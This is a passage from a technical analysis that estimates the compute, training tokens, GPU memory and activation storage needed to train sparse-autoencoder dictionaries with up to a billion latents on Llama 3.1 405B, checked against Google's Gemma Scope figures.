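Pretraining took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives these shares:

| Dictionaries | Dense FLOP | Share of pretraining | Sparse FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.35% | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.06% |
| All 126 layers | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 44% | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 7% |

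The formula gives the same answer for all layers. With 1,024 latents per dimension and a T/D of 0.00256, R is 1,024 × 0.00256 / 6, or 44%, with dense training, and a sixth of that is 7%.

Together, these 126 dictionaries would have 2.1 billion latents, so in one sense a company that can pretrain such a model can already afford billions of latents. Templeton and colleagues expect full coverage to take more compute than pretraining. That can be right only if the dictionaries are much wider than OpenAI's, train for much longer, or both. Longer training is likely, because OpenAI had to stop its own run early.

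Dictionaries would take more compute relative to pretraining for a small model. For Gemma 2 9B, which Google trained on 8 trillion tokens, dictionaries of the same width and token budget at all 42 layers would take 2.7 times the compute of pretraining if trained densely, or 46% of it with sparse kernels. Academic groups that work on small models may therefore overestimate the relative compute a frontier lab would need.

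The lab must also run Llama on the training text to get the activations. A forward pass takes a third as much compute as pretraining on the same text, so one pass over the dictionary's tokens adds T/(3D) to the compute ratio. For 40 billion tokens, that is 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.09% of pretraining. For a dictionary at only one layer, trained with sparse kernels, collecting the activations takes more compute than training on them, although the lab can save a little by stopping the forward pass at that layer. With dictionaries at every layer, a single pass can supply all 126, and 0.09% is small next to 7%. This requires the lab to store the activations or train all the dictionaries at once, and neither is easy.

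For a given subject model and token budget, training compute depends only on the total number of latents. A single dictionary with 2³⁰ latents would take as much compute to train as 126 dictionaries with the same total. On 40 billion tokens, either would take 3.7% of Llama's pretraining compute with sparse kernels, or 22% without them. The single dictionary is surely harder to train well on so few tokens, so comparing the two at equal token budgets probably understates the compute it would need.

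The bill changes completely with 2³⁰ latents at every layer. The dictionaries then have 65,536 latents per dimension, and each is about 11,000 times as large as the layer it is trained on. Setting R to 1 and solving for T gives the token budget at which the dictionaries cost as much as pretraining:

sparse: T = 36 × 15.6 trillion / 65,536 = 8.6 billion tokens

dense: T = 6 × 15.6 trillion / 65,536 = 1.4 billion tokens

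Even the larger of these token budgets is only about a fifth of what OpenAI used for a dictionary one sixty-fourth as wide. It provides eight tokens per latent, compared with about 2,400 in OpenAI's run. If the lab kept to 40 billion tokens, then with sparse kernels the full set would take 4.7 times as much compute as pretraining, and without them 28 times as much. A wider dictionary probably also needs more tokens than a narrow one.

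For a model like Llama, the same equation gives the width at which training a dictionary on every layer with 40 billion tokens would take as much compute as pretraining the model. That width is 230 million latents with sparse kernels but only 38 million with dense training, which is barely wider than the largest dictionary Anthropic trained in 2024.

### A test on Gemma Scope

Nobody has carried out the project these formulas describe, but they can be tested on a real one. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released a large set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models and reported their widths, sites, token budgets and total compute. The dictionaries are much narrower than OpenAI's, with between 16,384 and about a million latents, but they cover every layer of two models.

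Each layer has three sites: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward network, and the residual stream after both. The last two have the dimension of the residual stream. The dimension of the first is the number of heads times the size of each head, which is 2,048 for the 2B model and 4,096 for the 9B model.

The biggest item in the set is a dictionary of 131,072 latents at every site of the 9B model, trained on 8 billion tokens. The three dimensions add up to 11,264 per layer, so the cost is:

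12 × 131,072 × 11,264 × 42 layers × 8 billion = 5.95 × 10²¹ FLOP

The other items follow in the same way:

| Model | Width | Sites | Dictionaries | Tokens (billions) | FLOP (10²¹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 16K | All | 78 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 2B | 65K | All | 78 | 8 | 1.09 |
| 2B | 32K, 131K, 262K, 524K | Residual stream, one layer | 4 | 8 | 0.21 |
| 2B | 1M | Residual stream, three layers | 3 | 16 | 1.39 |
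| 9B | 16K | All | 126 | 4 | 0.37 |
| 9B | 131K | All | 126 | 8 | 5.95 |
| 9B | 32K, 65K, 262K, 524K | Residual stream, one layer | 4 | 8 | 0.30 |
| 9B | 1M | Residual stream, three layers | 3 | 16 | 2.16 |
| 27B | 131K | Residual stream, three layers | 3 | 8 | 0.17 |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | 16K, 131K | Residual stream, three layers | 6 | 4 or 8 | 0.14 |
| Total | | | 431 | | 11.9 |

The widths in the table add up to 34 million latents, which agrees with Google's count of more than 30 million. The six dictionaries with a million latents each account for 30% of the FLOP, though they are just over 1% of the dictionaries.

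The total of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP counts each of the 431 dictionaries once. Lieberum and colleagues trained each at several levels of sparsity, by varying the penalty on active latents, and released more than 2,000 versions in all. At 2,000 versions, the average is about 4.6 per dictionary, which brings the total to 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. Five per dictionary would bring it to 6.0 × 10²² FLOP.

Lieberum and colleagues put the compute used to train Gemma Scope at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, so it was at least 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), put it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. With 9.2 billion parameters, including the vocabulary table, and 8 trillion tokens, that model took about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and 15% of that is 6.7 × 10²². Google's two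 estimates are both consistent with roughly 6.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The formula accounts for between 85% and 92% of the reported compute. Running the Gemma models once over the text to collect activations would explain about 0.1 × 10²² FLOP of the gap, and a set of transcoders for the 2B model, which Lieberum and colleagues also released, would explain about 0.02 × 10²². The remaining 0.4 to 0.8 × 10²² could be experiments that were not part of the release. Lieberum and colleagues mention tuning runs across several layers and sites, and they valued being able to retrain dictionaries at will. Rounding could also explain a good part of the difference, since "over 2,000" dictionaries and "about 15%" are round numbers.

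The test can distinguish dense training from sparse training. If Google had counted only the encoder's forward pass, the total would be about 1 × 10²² FLOP, less than a sixth of the reported figure.

A timing in the same paper also supports the count of 12nd FLOP per token. Lieberum and colleagues processed one batch of 4,096 tokens for a 131K-latent dictionary in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, and they calculated that this used 50.8% of the chips' peak speed. With the 9B model's residual stream as input, 12nd FLOP per token comes to 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOP for the batch. That implies a peak of 126 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, which is within a few percent of Google's specification of 123 trillion.

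Covering the 9B model once, with one dictionary of 131K latents on the residual stream after each of its 42 layers, would have taken only 0.43% of its pretraining compute, far less than the 15% figure. Covering three sites per layer raises the share to 1.3%, and training everything at five levels of sparsity raises it to 6.7%. The rest of the 15% went to other widths, other models, and whatever Google trained but didn't release.

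Google trained Gemma 2 9B by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the predictions of a larger one, and the 15% also excludes the compute for generating those predictions. *Gemma 2* indicates that the larger model was the 27B one. Running it over 8 trillion tokens would have taken another 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as training the 9B model itself. Including that compute would reduce Gemma Scope's share to under 8%.

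A lab that wanted only one dictionary per site could avoid most of the repeated training, especially with TopK. Zhuo and colleagues found that hitting a target number of active latents with JumpReLU, the rule Google used, took repeated searches, which required substantial compute for large dictionaries. Learning rates still need tuning under either rule, but both teams behind the large 2024 dictionaries tuned them on smaller runs and extrapolated. A lab training a billion-latent dictionary would have little alternative, since each extra attempt at full width would take as much compute as the first.

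## How many tokens a billion-latent dictionary needs

A dictionary with a billion latents almost certainly needs more than the 40 billion training tokens that OpenAI used for a dictionary one sixty-fourth as wide. A realistic token budget depends on when the lab stops training, and that choice can affect the cost more than sparse kernels do.

### When to stop training

Researchers use two stopping rules. Under the fixed-compute rule, a lab sets the amount of compute and finds the width and number of tokens that give the lowest error. Compute is proportional to width times tokens, so a dictionary twice as wide gets half as many tokens. At that optimum, the dictionary is still improving when training stops. Labs plan language-model pretraining this way, and in April 2024 Anthropic applied the method to dictionaries in tests on a four-layer transformer.

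Under the convergence rule, the lab picks a width and trains until further tokens barely reduce the error. This takes more compute for a given width, but it brings the dictionary's error close to the lowest achievable at that width.

Gao and colleagues call the fixed-compute rule "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. A lab wants low error from a language model because it uses the model's predictions. Researchers want a dictionary for its latents, and a wider dictionary can reach a lower error without having better latents. In practice, Gao and colleagues would like a token budget between those given by the two rules.

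The fixed-compute rule may have contributed to the 65% rate of dead latents in Anthropic's largest run. Templeton and colleagues used the rule to set the number of training steps, but it is based only on the loss and does not directly account for dead latents.

### How the token budget grows with width

Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens dictionaries of different widths needed to converge. The number grew roughly as n^0.6 on GPT-2 small and n^0.65 on GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. With the GPT-4 exponent, a dictionary ten times as wide needs about 4.5 times as many tokens, and one 64 times as wide needs about 15 times as many.

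These exponents are rough. Gao and colleagues call the individual fits noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only widely spaced learning rates and the number of tokens to convergence depends on the learning rate. The series omits the 16-million-latent dictionary because it never converged.

The learning rate may also explain much of the growth. The largest rate at which training still converged fell as 1/√n, so a dictionary 64 times as wide needs a learning rate an eighth as large. If convergence takes proportionally longer at lower rates, the token budget grows as n^0.5, close to what OpenAI measured. In that case the exponent depends partly on the optimizer, and a better optimizer could lower it.

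Under the fixed-compute rule, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found that the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps as the compute budget rose, though they warned that this might change at higher budgets. They published no exponents. If, for example, width grew by a factor of 10^0.55 and steps by 10^0.45 for every tenfold increase in compute, tokens would grow as width^0.82, and a dictionary 64 times as wide would need 30 times as many tokens.

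### How much each latent has to learn from

Gao and colleagues warn that sublinear growth "must break at some point". If the token budget keeps growing more slowly than the width, the number of tokens each latent learns from falls towards zero.

The average is easy to calculate. If 32 latents are active on each token, a run of T tokens produces 32 × T activations, which n latents have to share:

activations per latent = 32 × T / n

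With OpenAI's width and token budget, each latent fires an average of 32 × 40 billion / 16.8 million times during training, or about 76,000. With the same number of tokens and 2³⁰ latents, the average falls to about 1,200. The table also includes the longer runs that the two growth rules would require.

| Width | Tokens | Average activations per latent | Appearances of a one-in-a-billion concept |
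|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | 40 billion | 76,000 | 40 |
| 1.07 billion | 40 billion | 1,200 | 40 |
| 1.07 billion | 597 billion (n^0.65) | 18,000 | 600 |
| 1.07 billion | 2.6 trillion (proportional to n) | 76,000 | 2,600 |

An average of 18,000 activations per latent doesn't show how seldom the rare latents activate, and those latents are the reason for building such a wide dictionary. If the latents' frequencies followed Zipf's law, half of the latents in a billion-latent dictionary would activate fewer than about 110 times in 40 billion tokens, even though the average is 1,200.

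Common latents contribute most of the reconstruction error, so the total error can level off while many rare latents are still poorly trained. This could be why the measured exponent is below 1. A dictionary can then meet the convergence criterion without having learned the concepts that the extra width was meant to capture.

A simplified calculation suggests that 40 examples of a concept are enough to identify its direction roughly. Suppose each activation vector is the sum of 32 perpendicular directions of equal strength, one of which belongs to the rare concept. A single vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.18 with that direction. Averaging many vectors that contain the concept preserves its direction, while the other 31 contributions partly cancel if they vary independently. The average's similarity to the concept's direction reaches 0.75 with 40 examples and 0.98 with 600.

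In real training, the rest of the dictionary can account for much of what the other 31 directions contribute, which makes the latent easier to learn than this calculation assumes. But training has no labels for the 40 tokens that contain the latent's concept, and those tokens may all come from two or three documents, which would make the other contributions far from independent.

Labs can also give latents more to learn from without adding tokens. In the recipe Anthropic described in January 2025, about 10,000 latents activate on each token at the start of training, and the sparsity penalty then rises over the whole run. Early on, each latent therefore gets about 300 times as many activations as it would with 32 active per token. The recipe also adds a small penalty that gives inactive latents a gradient, which Anthropic found extremely helpful in reducing dead latents. This gradient pushes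 an inactive latent towards activating on text in general, so the latent still needs examples to learn a particular rare concept.

### The projected bill for Llama 3.1 405B

The projections below scale up from OpenAI's dictionary of 16.8 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens, and assume one dictionary on the residual stream after each of Llama's 126 layers. The token budget either stays at 40 billion, grows as n^0.65, or grows in proportion to n, the number of latents. The last two columns give the cost ratio, R.

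| Latents per layer | Token rule | Tokens per dictionary | R, sparse kernels | R, dense training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | Starting point | 40 billion | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 268 million | Fixed | 40 billion | 1.2 | 7 |
| 268 million | n^0.65 | 243 billion | 7 | 42 |
| 268 million | Proportional to n | 640 billion | 19 | 112 |
| 1.07 billion | Fixed | 40 billion | 4.7 | 28 |
| 1.07 billion | n^0.65 | 597 billion | 70 | 418 |
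| 1.07 billion | Proportional to n | 2.6 trillion | 300 | 1,800 |

The entry of 70 comes from these steps, starting from a dictionary 64 times as wide as OpenAI's:

tokens = 40 billion × 64^0.65 = 40 billion × 14.9 = 597 billion

FLOP per dictionary = 2 × 1.07 billion × 16,384 × 597 billion = 2.1 × 10²⁵

FLOP for all layers = 126 × 2.1 × 10²⁵ = 2.65 × 10²⁷

R = 2.65 × 10²⁷ / 3.8 × 10²⁵ = 70

Dense training takes six times as much compute, so R is 418. With the GPT-2 exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.65, the token budget would be 485 billion, and R would be 57 with sparse kernels and 340 without them.

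Compute grows much faster than the number of latents under either growth rule. Doubling the number of latents multiplies compute by 3.1 if tokens grow as n^0.65, and by four if tokens grow in proportion to n. Going from 16.8 million latents to a billion therefore raises the compute required from 7% of pretraining compute to 70 times pretraining compute under the first rule, or 300 times under the second.

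Training a single dictionary with 2³⁰ latents on one layer would take 55% of Llama's pretraining compute under the n^0.65 rule with sparse kernels, and 2.4 times the pretraining compute under the proportional rule. Collecting the activations takes much less, about 5.5% of pretraining compute for one pass over 2.6 trillion tokens.

Templeton and colleagues were right to expect full coverage to take much more compute than training the model, if full coverage means something like a billion latents at every layer. Even at 268 million latents per layer, the sparse-kernel total exceeds pretraining compute under all three rules.

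### Newer evidence on token budgets

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov ran the most direct test of these rules since OpenAI's paper in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026). They trained dictionaries with between 16,000 and 128,000 latents on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller relative of the 405B model, with an average of 32 latents active per token. They varied the total number of training tokens and the number of distinct tokens separately, repeating tokens where needed to reach the total. The main experiment had 96 runs, covering three totals of up to 1.28 billion tokens and eight levels of repetition.

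Repetition worked well up to a point. Each dictionary needed a certain number of distinct tokens, and beyond that number fresh text gave almost no improvement over repeated text. At the largest budget, the number doubled each time the width doubled:

| Width | Distinct tokens needed | Distinct tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20–40 million | 1,200–2,400 |
| 32,000 | 40–80 million | 1,200–2,400 |
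| 64,000 | 80–160 million | 1,200–2,400 |
| 128,000 | 160–320 million | 1,200–2,400 |

If the pattern held at 2³⁰ latents, each dictionary would need between 1.3 and 2.6 trillion distinct tokens. The upper figure matches the proportional row of the cost table and comes from a different measurement, so it supports proportional growth, though less tightly than the neat doubling suggests. Koriagin and colleagues tested only buffer sizes that were powers of two apart, so they know each requirement only to within a factor of two. Across an eightfold range of widths, any exponent between about 0.67 and 1.33 could have produced the same table.

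They also fitted a formula to all 96 runs. It predicts explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reconstructs. For runs without repetition it is:

explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 × n^(−0.486) − 0.440 × T^(−0.477)

n is the number of latents in thousands, and T is the number of training tokens in millions. With these units, the formula reproduces the measured values. The term with n is the loss from having too few latents, and the term with T is the loss from training on too few tokens.

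The fixed-compute rule follows from this formula. For a given product of n and T, explained variance is highest when a small percentage increase in width would help as much as the same percentage increase in tokens. This happens when T is proportional to n^(0.486/0.477), or n^1.02, so the best token budget grows almost in proportion to width. Anthropic found that width should grow somewhat faster than tokens, which implies an exponent below 1. The two results disagree slightly, but they are based on different training losses and subject models.

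The formula gives a best budget of about 35 billion tokens at OpenAI's width, close to the 40 billion that OpenAI used, and about 2.4 trillion at 2³⁰ latents. Some of the agreement with OpenAI's budget must be luck, because the widest dictionary in the fit had about a hundredth as many latents as OpenAI's. It had about an eight-thousandth of 2³⁰. Koriagin and colleagues tested a much smaller extrapolation by fitting the formula to the three narrower dictionaries and predicting the widest. The formula predicted well at the largest token budget but less well at smaller ones, where the widest dictionary was undertrained.

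Still, the result conflicts with the n^0.65 row. A dictionary trained to its best fixed-compute budget is still improving when training stops, so convergence should take more tokens. Yet the n^0.65 rule has a billion-latent dictionary converging after 597 billion tokens, a quarter of the 2.4 trillion that the formula gives for the best fixed-compute budget. Either OpenAI's exponent rises well before a billion latents, or the projection starts from too few tokens, or the formula fails at this scale. The first two are likely for other reasons as well. The proportional row, with R between 300 and 1,800, therefore looks like the better guess for a billion latents, even though it has the highest projected cost of the three.

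Repeating tokens wouldn't reduce the compute much. The dictionary does the same arithmetic on a repeated token as on a new one, so repetition saves only runs of the subject model. Wider dictionaries also benefited less from repeats. In the fitted law, the number of repeats at which the benefit fades falls from about 24 at 16,000 latents to eight at 128,000, and extrapolating to a billion latents gives less than one. If that is even roughly right, nearly all of the 2.6 trillion tokens would have to be distinct. Llama's 15.6 trillion pretraining tokens would be enough, but replaying a small sample could not meet the token requirement implied by OpenAI's exponent.

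Token needs could also grow faster than width. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models training as allocating latents to features. If every feature is a single direction, n latents go to the n most common features. In the paper's simulation, the frequency of the ith feature falls as i^(−1.5). The number of tokens needed for the rarest of these n features to appear a fixed number of times would then grow as n^1.5. Scaling up from OpenAI's run at that rate, a billion latents would take 20 trillion tokens, more than Meta used to pretrain Llama, and R would be about 2,400 with sparse kernels.

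The exponent of 1.5 was illustrative, and Anthropic's test with chemical elements, cities and other names suggests a value closer to 1. The same simulation also shows how a dictionary could need less text. When the most common feature is a curved surface that latents can cover ever more finely, a dictionary with 100 million latents captures only three million features. Latents that divide up a common feature activate often, so they need few tokens, but a lab wouldn't pay for a billion latents to get more of them. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way.

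### Why 40 billion tokens is probably too low a starting point

Every row of the cost table scales with the 40 billion tokens of OpenAI's run, which ended before the dictionary converged. Gao and colleagues suggest that more training tokens and more latents might help with the many GPT-4 latents that have no clear meaning. They trained their L1 baselines for GPT-2 small longer than the GPT-4 dictionary, making eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, or 51 billion in total.

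Compared with other published runs, OpenAI's had very few tokens for its width:

| Dictionary | Width | Tokens | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, narrowest | 16,384 | 4 billion | 244,000 |
| Gemma Scope, 131K | 131,072 | 8 billion | 61,000 |
| Gemma Scope, widest | 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 15,300 |
| Koriagin and colleagues, widest | 131,072 | 1.28 billion | 9,800 |
| Anthropic's small-model tests, April 2024 | 131,072 | 0.82 billion | 6,250 |
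| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 16.8 million | 40 billion | 2,400 |

Lieberum and colleagues chose the Gemma Scope token budgets and didn't present them as the minimum for convergence. The narrowest dictionaries probably had far more text than they needed, since dictionaries of the same width in the Llama 8B experiments gained almost nothing between 640 million and 1.28 billion tokens. Applying the n^0.65 rule to Gemma Scope's narrowest dictionaries therefore likely overestimates the tokens needed at OpenAI's width. It gives 362 billion, nine times what OpenAI used.

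The widest dictionary in the Llama 8B experiments is a better guide. Its explained variance was 0.711 after 640 million tokens, or 4,900 per latent, and 0.720 after twice as many. It was therefore still improving at 4,900 tokens per latent, twice as many as OpenAI's dictionary had. If OpenAI's dictionary needed at least the 9,800 tokens per latent of the longer run, it should have been trained on at least 164 billion tokens. That would multiply every value of R in the cost table by about four.

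The fitted formula implies a similar correction. At the token budget that is best for a fixed amount of compute, having too few tokens lowers explained variance about as much as having too few latents. Halving the loss due to too few tokens would take 4.3 times as many tokens. A lab that wanted dictionaries close to convergence could therefore have an R of more than 1,000 for a billion latents per layer, even with sparse kernels.

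### The assumptions that matter most

The number of latents per layer has the largest effect, and it is also the least certain. If a layer of Llama needs 200 million latents, R is about 10 under the proportional rule with sparse kernels. If it needs five billion, R is about 6,500. The other assumptions change the total as follows, for dictionaries with 2³⁰ latents:

| Assumption | Range | Effect on R |
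|---|---|---|
| Token rule | Fixed budget to proportional growth | 64 times |
| Number of dictionaries | 13 to 126 | 10 times |
| Training code | Sparse kernels to dense | 6 times |
| Starting budget | 40 billion to 164 billion tokens | 4 times |
| Convergence exponent | 0.6 to 0.65 | 1.2 times |

The number of dictionaries is the easiest of these for a lab to change. With one dictionary for every ten layers, sparse kernels and the n^0.65 rule, R falls from 70 to about 7. Under the proportional rule, it falls from 300 to 31. Both still exceed pretraining compute, but a project that needs 7 times that compute is much more practical than one that needs 1,800 times.

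The table of projected costs also applies one rule to all 126 layers, though some layers may need wider dictionaries than others. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analyzed 844 of the Gemma Scope dictionaries, covering all 68 layers of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. The rate at which wider dictionaries reduced the error varied by layer and was related to the geometry of the activations. In separate tests on synthetic data, the rate depended on the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways nearby activations can vary. Earlier studies had found that intrinsic dimension tends to peak in a model's middle layers.

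These results concern dictionary width, whose effect is hard to separate from that of token count in Gemma Scope because Google trained the wider dictionaries on more text. Koriagin and colleagues tested early, middle and late layers of Llama 3.1 8B with equal token budgets and found the same leveling-off in all three, but their dictionaries had only 32,000 latents. A lab planning a billion-latent project would need to measure the token exponent at several depths before trusting a single rule for the whole model.

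## Memory and activation storage

A dictionary has to fit in memory before a lab can train it, and a billion-latent dictionary for one layer of Llama 3.1 405B has about 87 times as many parameters as Llama itself. The lab also needs activations, which it can either save to disk or regenerate by running Llama again each time. A FLOP count leaves out both the memory requirement and the problem of supplying activations, yet these largely determine how many GPUs the lab needs at once and how many dictionaries it can train in parallel.

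### Parameters and optimizer state

Each latent has an encoder row and a decoder column, which together contain 32,768 parameters at Llama's hidden dimension of 16,384. A dictionary with 2³⁰ latents therefore has 35 trillion parameters.

Training takes several times more memory than the parameters alone. OpenAI and Google both trained their dictionaries with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient (the momentum) and one of the gradient's square (the variance). Large training runs usually do most of their arithmetic in 16-bit numbers but keep 32-bit copies for the updates. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting very large models into GPU memory, counts 16 bytes per parameter for this arrangement:

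| Item | Bytes per parameter | For 2³⁰ latents |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16-bit | 2 | 70 TB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 70 TB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 141 TB |
| Adam momentum, 32-bit | 4 | 141 TB |
| Adam variance, 32-bit | 4 | 141 TB |
| Total | 16 | 563 TB |

Training entirely in 32-bit numbers gives the same total of 16 bytes per weight, since the weight, its gradient and the two averages then take 4 bytes each. Either way, each latent takes half a megabyte.

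Meta pretrained Llama on H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Filling them completely, a lab would need the following numbers of GPUs:

| Model or dictionaries | Parameters | Memory for training | 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 6.5 TB | 81 |
| 16.8 million latents, one layer | 550 billion | 8.8 TB | 110 |
| 2³⁰ latents, one layer | 35 trillion | 563 TB | 7,000 |
| 16.8 million latents, all 126 layers | 69 trillion | 1.1 PB | 14,000 |
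| 2³⁰ latents, all 126 layers | 4,400 trillion | 71 PB | 890,000 |

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta pretrained Llama on up to 16,384 GPUs, which have a combined 1.3 PB of memory. A full set of 126 dictionaries at OpenAI's width would just fit on that cluster. With a billion latents per layer, the same cluster could hold only two dictionaries, and the full set would fill 54 such clusters.

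Details of the training recipe can change these totals by a quarter. Gao and colleagues kept a running average of the weights in all their experiments because it made training slightly less sensitive to the learning rate, and they considered the overhead small. At 2³⁰ latents, a 32-bit copy of that average would take another 141 TB, or the memory of 1,760 GPUs. Lieberum and colleagues set Adam's momentum coefficient to zero for Gemma Scope. The momentum then equals the latest gradient, so the optimizer could be written not to store it, which would save 141 TB.

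The lab also has to save its progress regularly, because a run on thousands of GPUs will have hardware failures. Each save writes 422 TB for the 32-bit weights and both averages. Meta's storage system for Llama could sustain 2 TB per second, so a save would take about three and a half minutes, which is tolerable a few times a day.

Even the finished dictionary takes 70 TB in 16-bit numbers, which fills 880 GPUs, while Llama fits on 11. The lab could keep the decoder in slower memory, since each token needs only a few of its columns. But the encoder has to compute every latent's strength for every token, and it fills 440 GPUs by itself.

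### Splitting a dictionary among GPUs

Meta split each copy of Llama among 128 GPUs, partly by pipeline parallelism, in which each group of GPUs holds several consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. Meta could divide Llama's 126 layers into 16 stages of about eight. A dictionary has only two layers, the encoder and the decoder, so its pipeline could have at most two stages, and each stage of a billion-latent dictionary would still need the memory of 3,500 GPUs.

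Another common method, fully sharded data parallelism, fails for a related reason. Each GPU stores a slice of every layer, and the GPUs assemble each complete layer just before they use it. One layer of Llama has about 3.2 billion parameters and takes 6.4 GB in 16-bit numbers, so it fits easily on one GPU. The encoder of a billion-latent dictionary takes 35 TB, which is too much for one GPU. Gao and colleagues found that neither method applied to their own dictionaries because the dictionaries have very few layers.

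That leaves tensor parallelism, which cuts up the matrices themselves. For a dictionary, the natural cut is by latent, so each GPU holds the encoder rows and decoder columns of its own latents. A training step then goes like this:

1. Every GPU receives the same batch of activation vectors.
2. Each GPU computes the strengths of its own latents.
3. The GPUs exchange their strongest candidates, and the k largest overall stay active for each token.
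4. Each GPU adds up the decoder columns of its own active latents, which gives part of the rebuilt vector.
5. The GPUs sum these parts, compare the result with the original vector and update their own latents.

OpenAI split its 16-million-latent dictionary 512 ways, with about 32,768 latents on each GPU. If GPT-4's residual stream were as wide as Llama's, each GPU would have held about 17 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer state. At the same number of latents per GPU, a billion-latent dictionary would need 32,768 GPUs, twice as many as Meta used for Llama. The 7,000 GPUs are therefore a minimum that leaves no room for anything else in memory.

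The exchange in step 3 could become a bottleneck. If each of 7,000 GPUs sent its 32 strongest latents as candidates for every token in a batch of 131,072, each GPU would receive about 180 GB per step, at 6 bytes per candidate. Gao and colleagues capped the number of candidates from each GPU, and a similar cap would be essential at a billion latents.

The sum in step 5 is easier. One batch of rebuilt vectors takes up 4.3 GB in 16-bit numbers. In the standard ring method, GPUs pass partial sums around a circle. By the formula in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), each GPU would send about 8.6 GB and receive the same amount, which takes about 0.17 seconds over the 400-gigabit links in Meta's cluster. The encoder's arithmetic for the same batch would take 1.6 seconds on 7,000 GPUs, each running at the roughly 400 trillion FLOP per second that Meta achieved with Llama.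 Communication would therefore add about 10% to that time, ignoring delays that grow with the number of GPUs.

Data parallelism, in which each GPU or group of GPUs trains a full copy of the dictionary on different tokens, would require far more communication. The copies have to average their gradients after every step, and the gradients of a billion-latent dictionary take up 70 TB, about 16,000 times as much as a batch of rebuilt vectors.

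Published projects have also split dictionaries across devices, on a smaller scale. Lieberum and colleagues used data parallelism only for the narrowest dictionaries in Gemma Scope, where loading the activations took longer than the arithmetic, and split all the others by tensor parallelism as far as they could. McDougall and colleagues describe "extreme model sharding" with as little data parallelism as possible for the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries that span several layers.

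Outside the large companies, Draye, Palit and colleagues released free software that splits cross-layer transcoders across GPUs by latent (*CLT-Forge*, 2026). They trained one on the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 latents per layer, in about 17 hours on eight H100s. By their formula, it has about 18 billion parameters, which would take 290 GB at 16 bytes each, too much for one GPU. Splitting by latent also made training faster than data parallelism did.

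Compute limits training more than memory does. With sparse kernels, training one billion-latent dictionary on 597 billion tokens would take 7,000 GPUs about 86 days. Training all 126 dictionaries one after another on the same GPUs would take 30 years. To finish within a year, a lab could train them in four groups of about 32 on 225,000 GPUs. Holding them all at once would require 890,000 GPUs.

### Pre-activations

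The encoder computes a strength for every latent before TopK sets most of them to zero. These values, called pre-activations, also take up memory. With OpenAI's batch of 131,072 tokens and 2³⁰ latents, they come to:

131,072 × 1.07 billion × 2 bytes = 281 TB

That would fill another 3,500 GPUs. Dividing by the memory for the parameters and optimizer state gives a simple ratio:

(tokens per batch × n × 2) / (16 × 2 × n × d) = tokens per batch / (16 × d)

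With this batch size, the pre-activations take half as much memory as everything else, whatever the number of latents, because both grow in proportion to it. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that pre-activations were "much of the memory". If GPT-4's residual stream is narrower than Llama's, the pre-activations would have taken an even larger share.

A lab can, however, avoid holding all 281 TB at once by processing the batch in pieces and updating the parameters only after the last one. Zhuo and colleagues processed 8,192 tokens at a time when they trained their transcoder on Qwen3-8B. With pieces of that size, the pre-activations of a billion-latent dictionary would take 18 TB, or 3% of the memory needed for the parameters and optimizer state.

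The code could also work through the latents in blocks, keeping a running list of the k strongest for each token and discarding the rest. With k at 32, the final lists for a full batch take about 25 MB. OpenAI's extra loss term for dead latents would need a second list of the 512 strongest dead latents for each token, adding about 400 MB per batch.

Smaller batches would also save memory, and Google used batches of 4,096 tokens for Gemma Scope. But Gao and colleagues chose a large batch because it reduces the overhead of splitting a dictionary among many GPUs, and a billion-latent run would use far more GPUs than theirs.

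### Activations on disk

The disk space for a set of activations is easy to calculate:

bytes = tokens × sites × d × bytes per number

Gemma Scope provides a good test. Google stored 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes each, and the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions. For 8 billion tokens at one site, the formula gives:

8 billion × 1 × 3,584 × 4 = 115 TB

Lieberum and colleagues report about 100 TiB, which is close to 115 TB, or 104 TiB. A TiB is about 10% larger than a TB. For all three sites at every layer of the 2B and 9B models, the formula gives 18.4 PiB, compared with their figure of about 17 PiB. The longer runs, the three layers of the 27B model and the instruction-tuned model bring the total to 19.6 PiB. Google's total was about 20 PiB, including a reserve of extra tokens.

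More recently, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a dictionary on one layer of a much larger model, the trillion-parameter, open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. According to its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens, which took about 33 TB after compression. Kimi K2's residual stream has 7,168 dimensions, so the formula gives 43 TB before compression at 16 bits per number.

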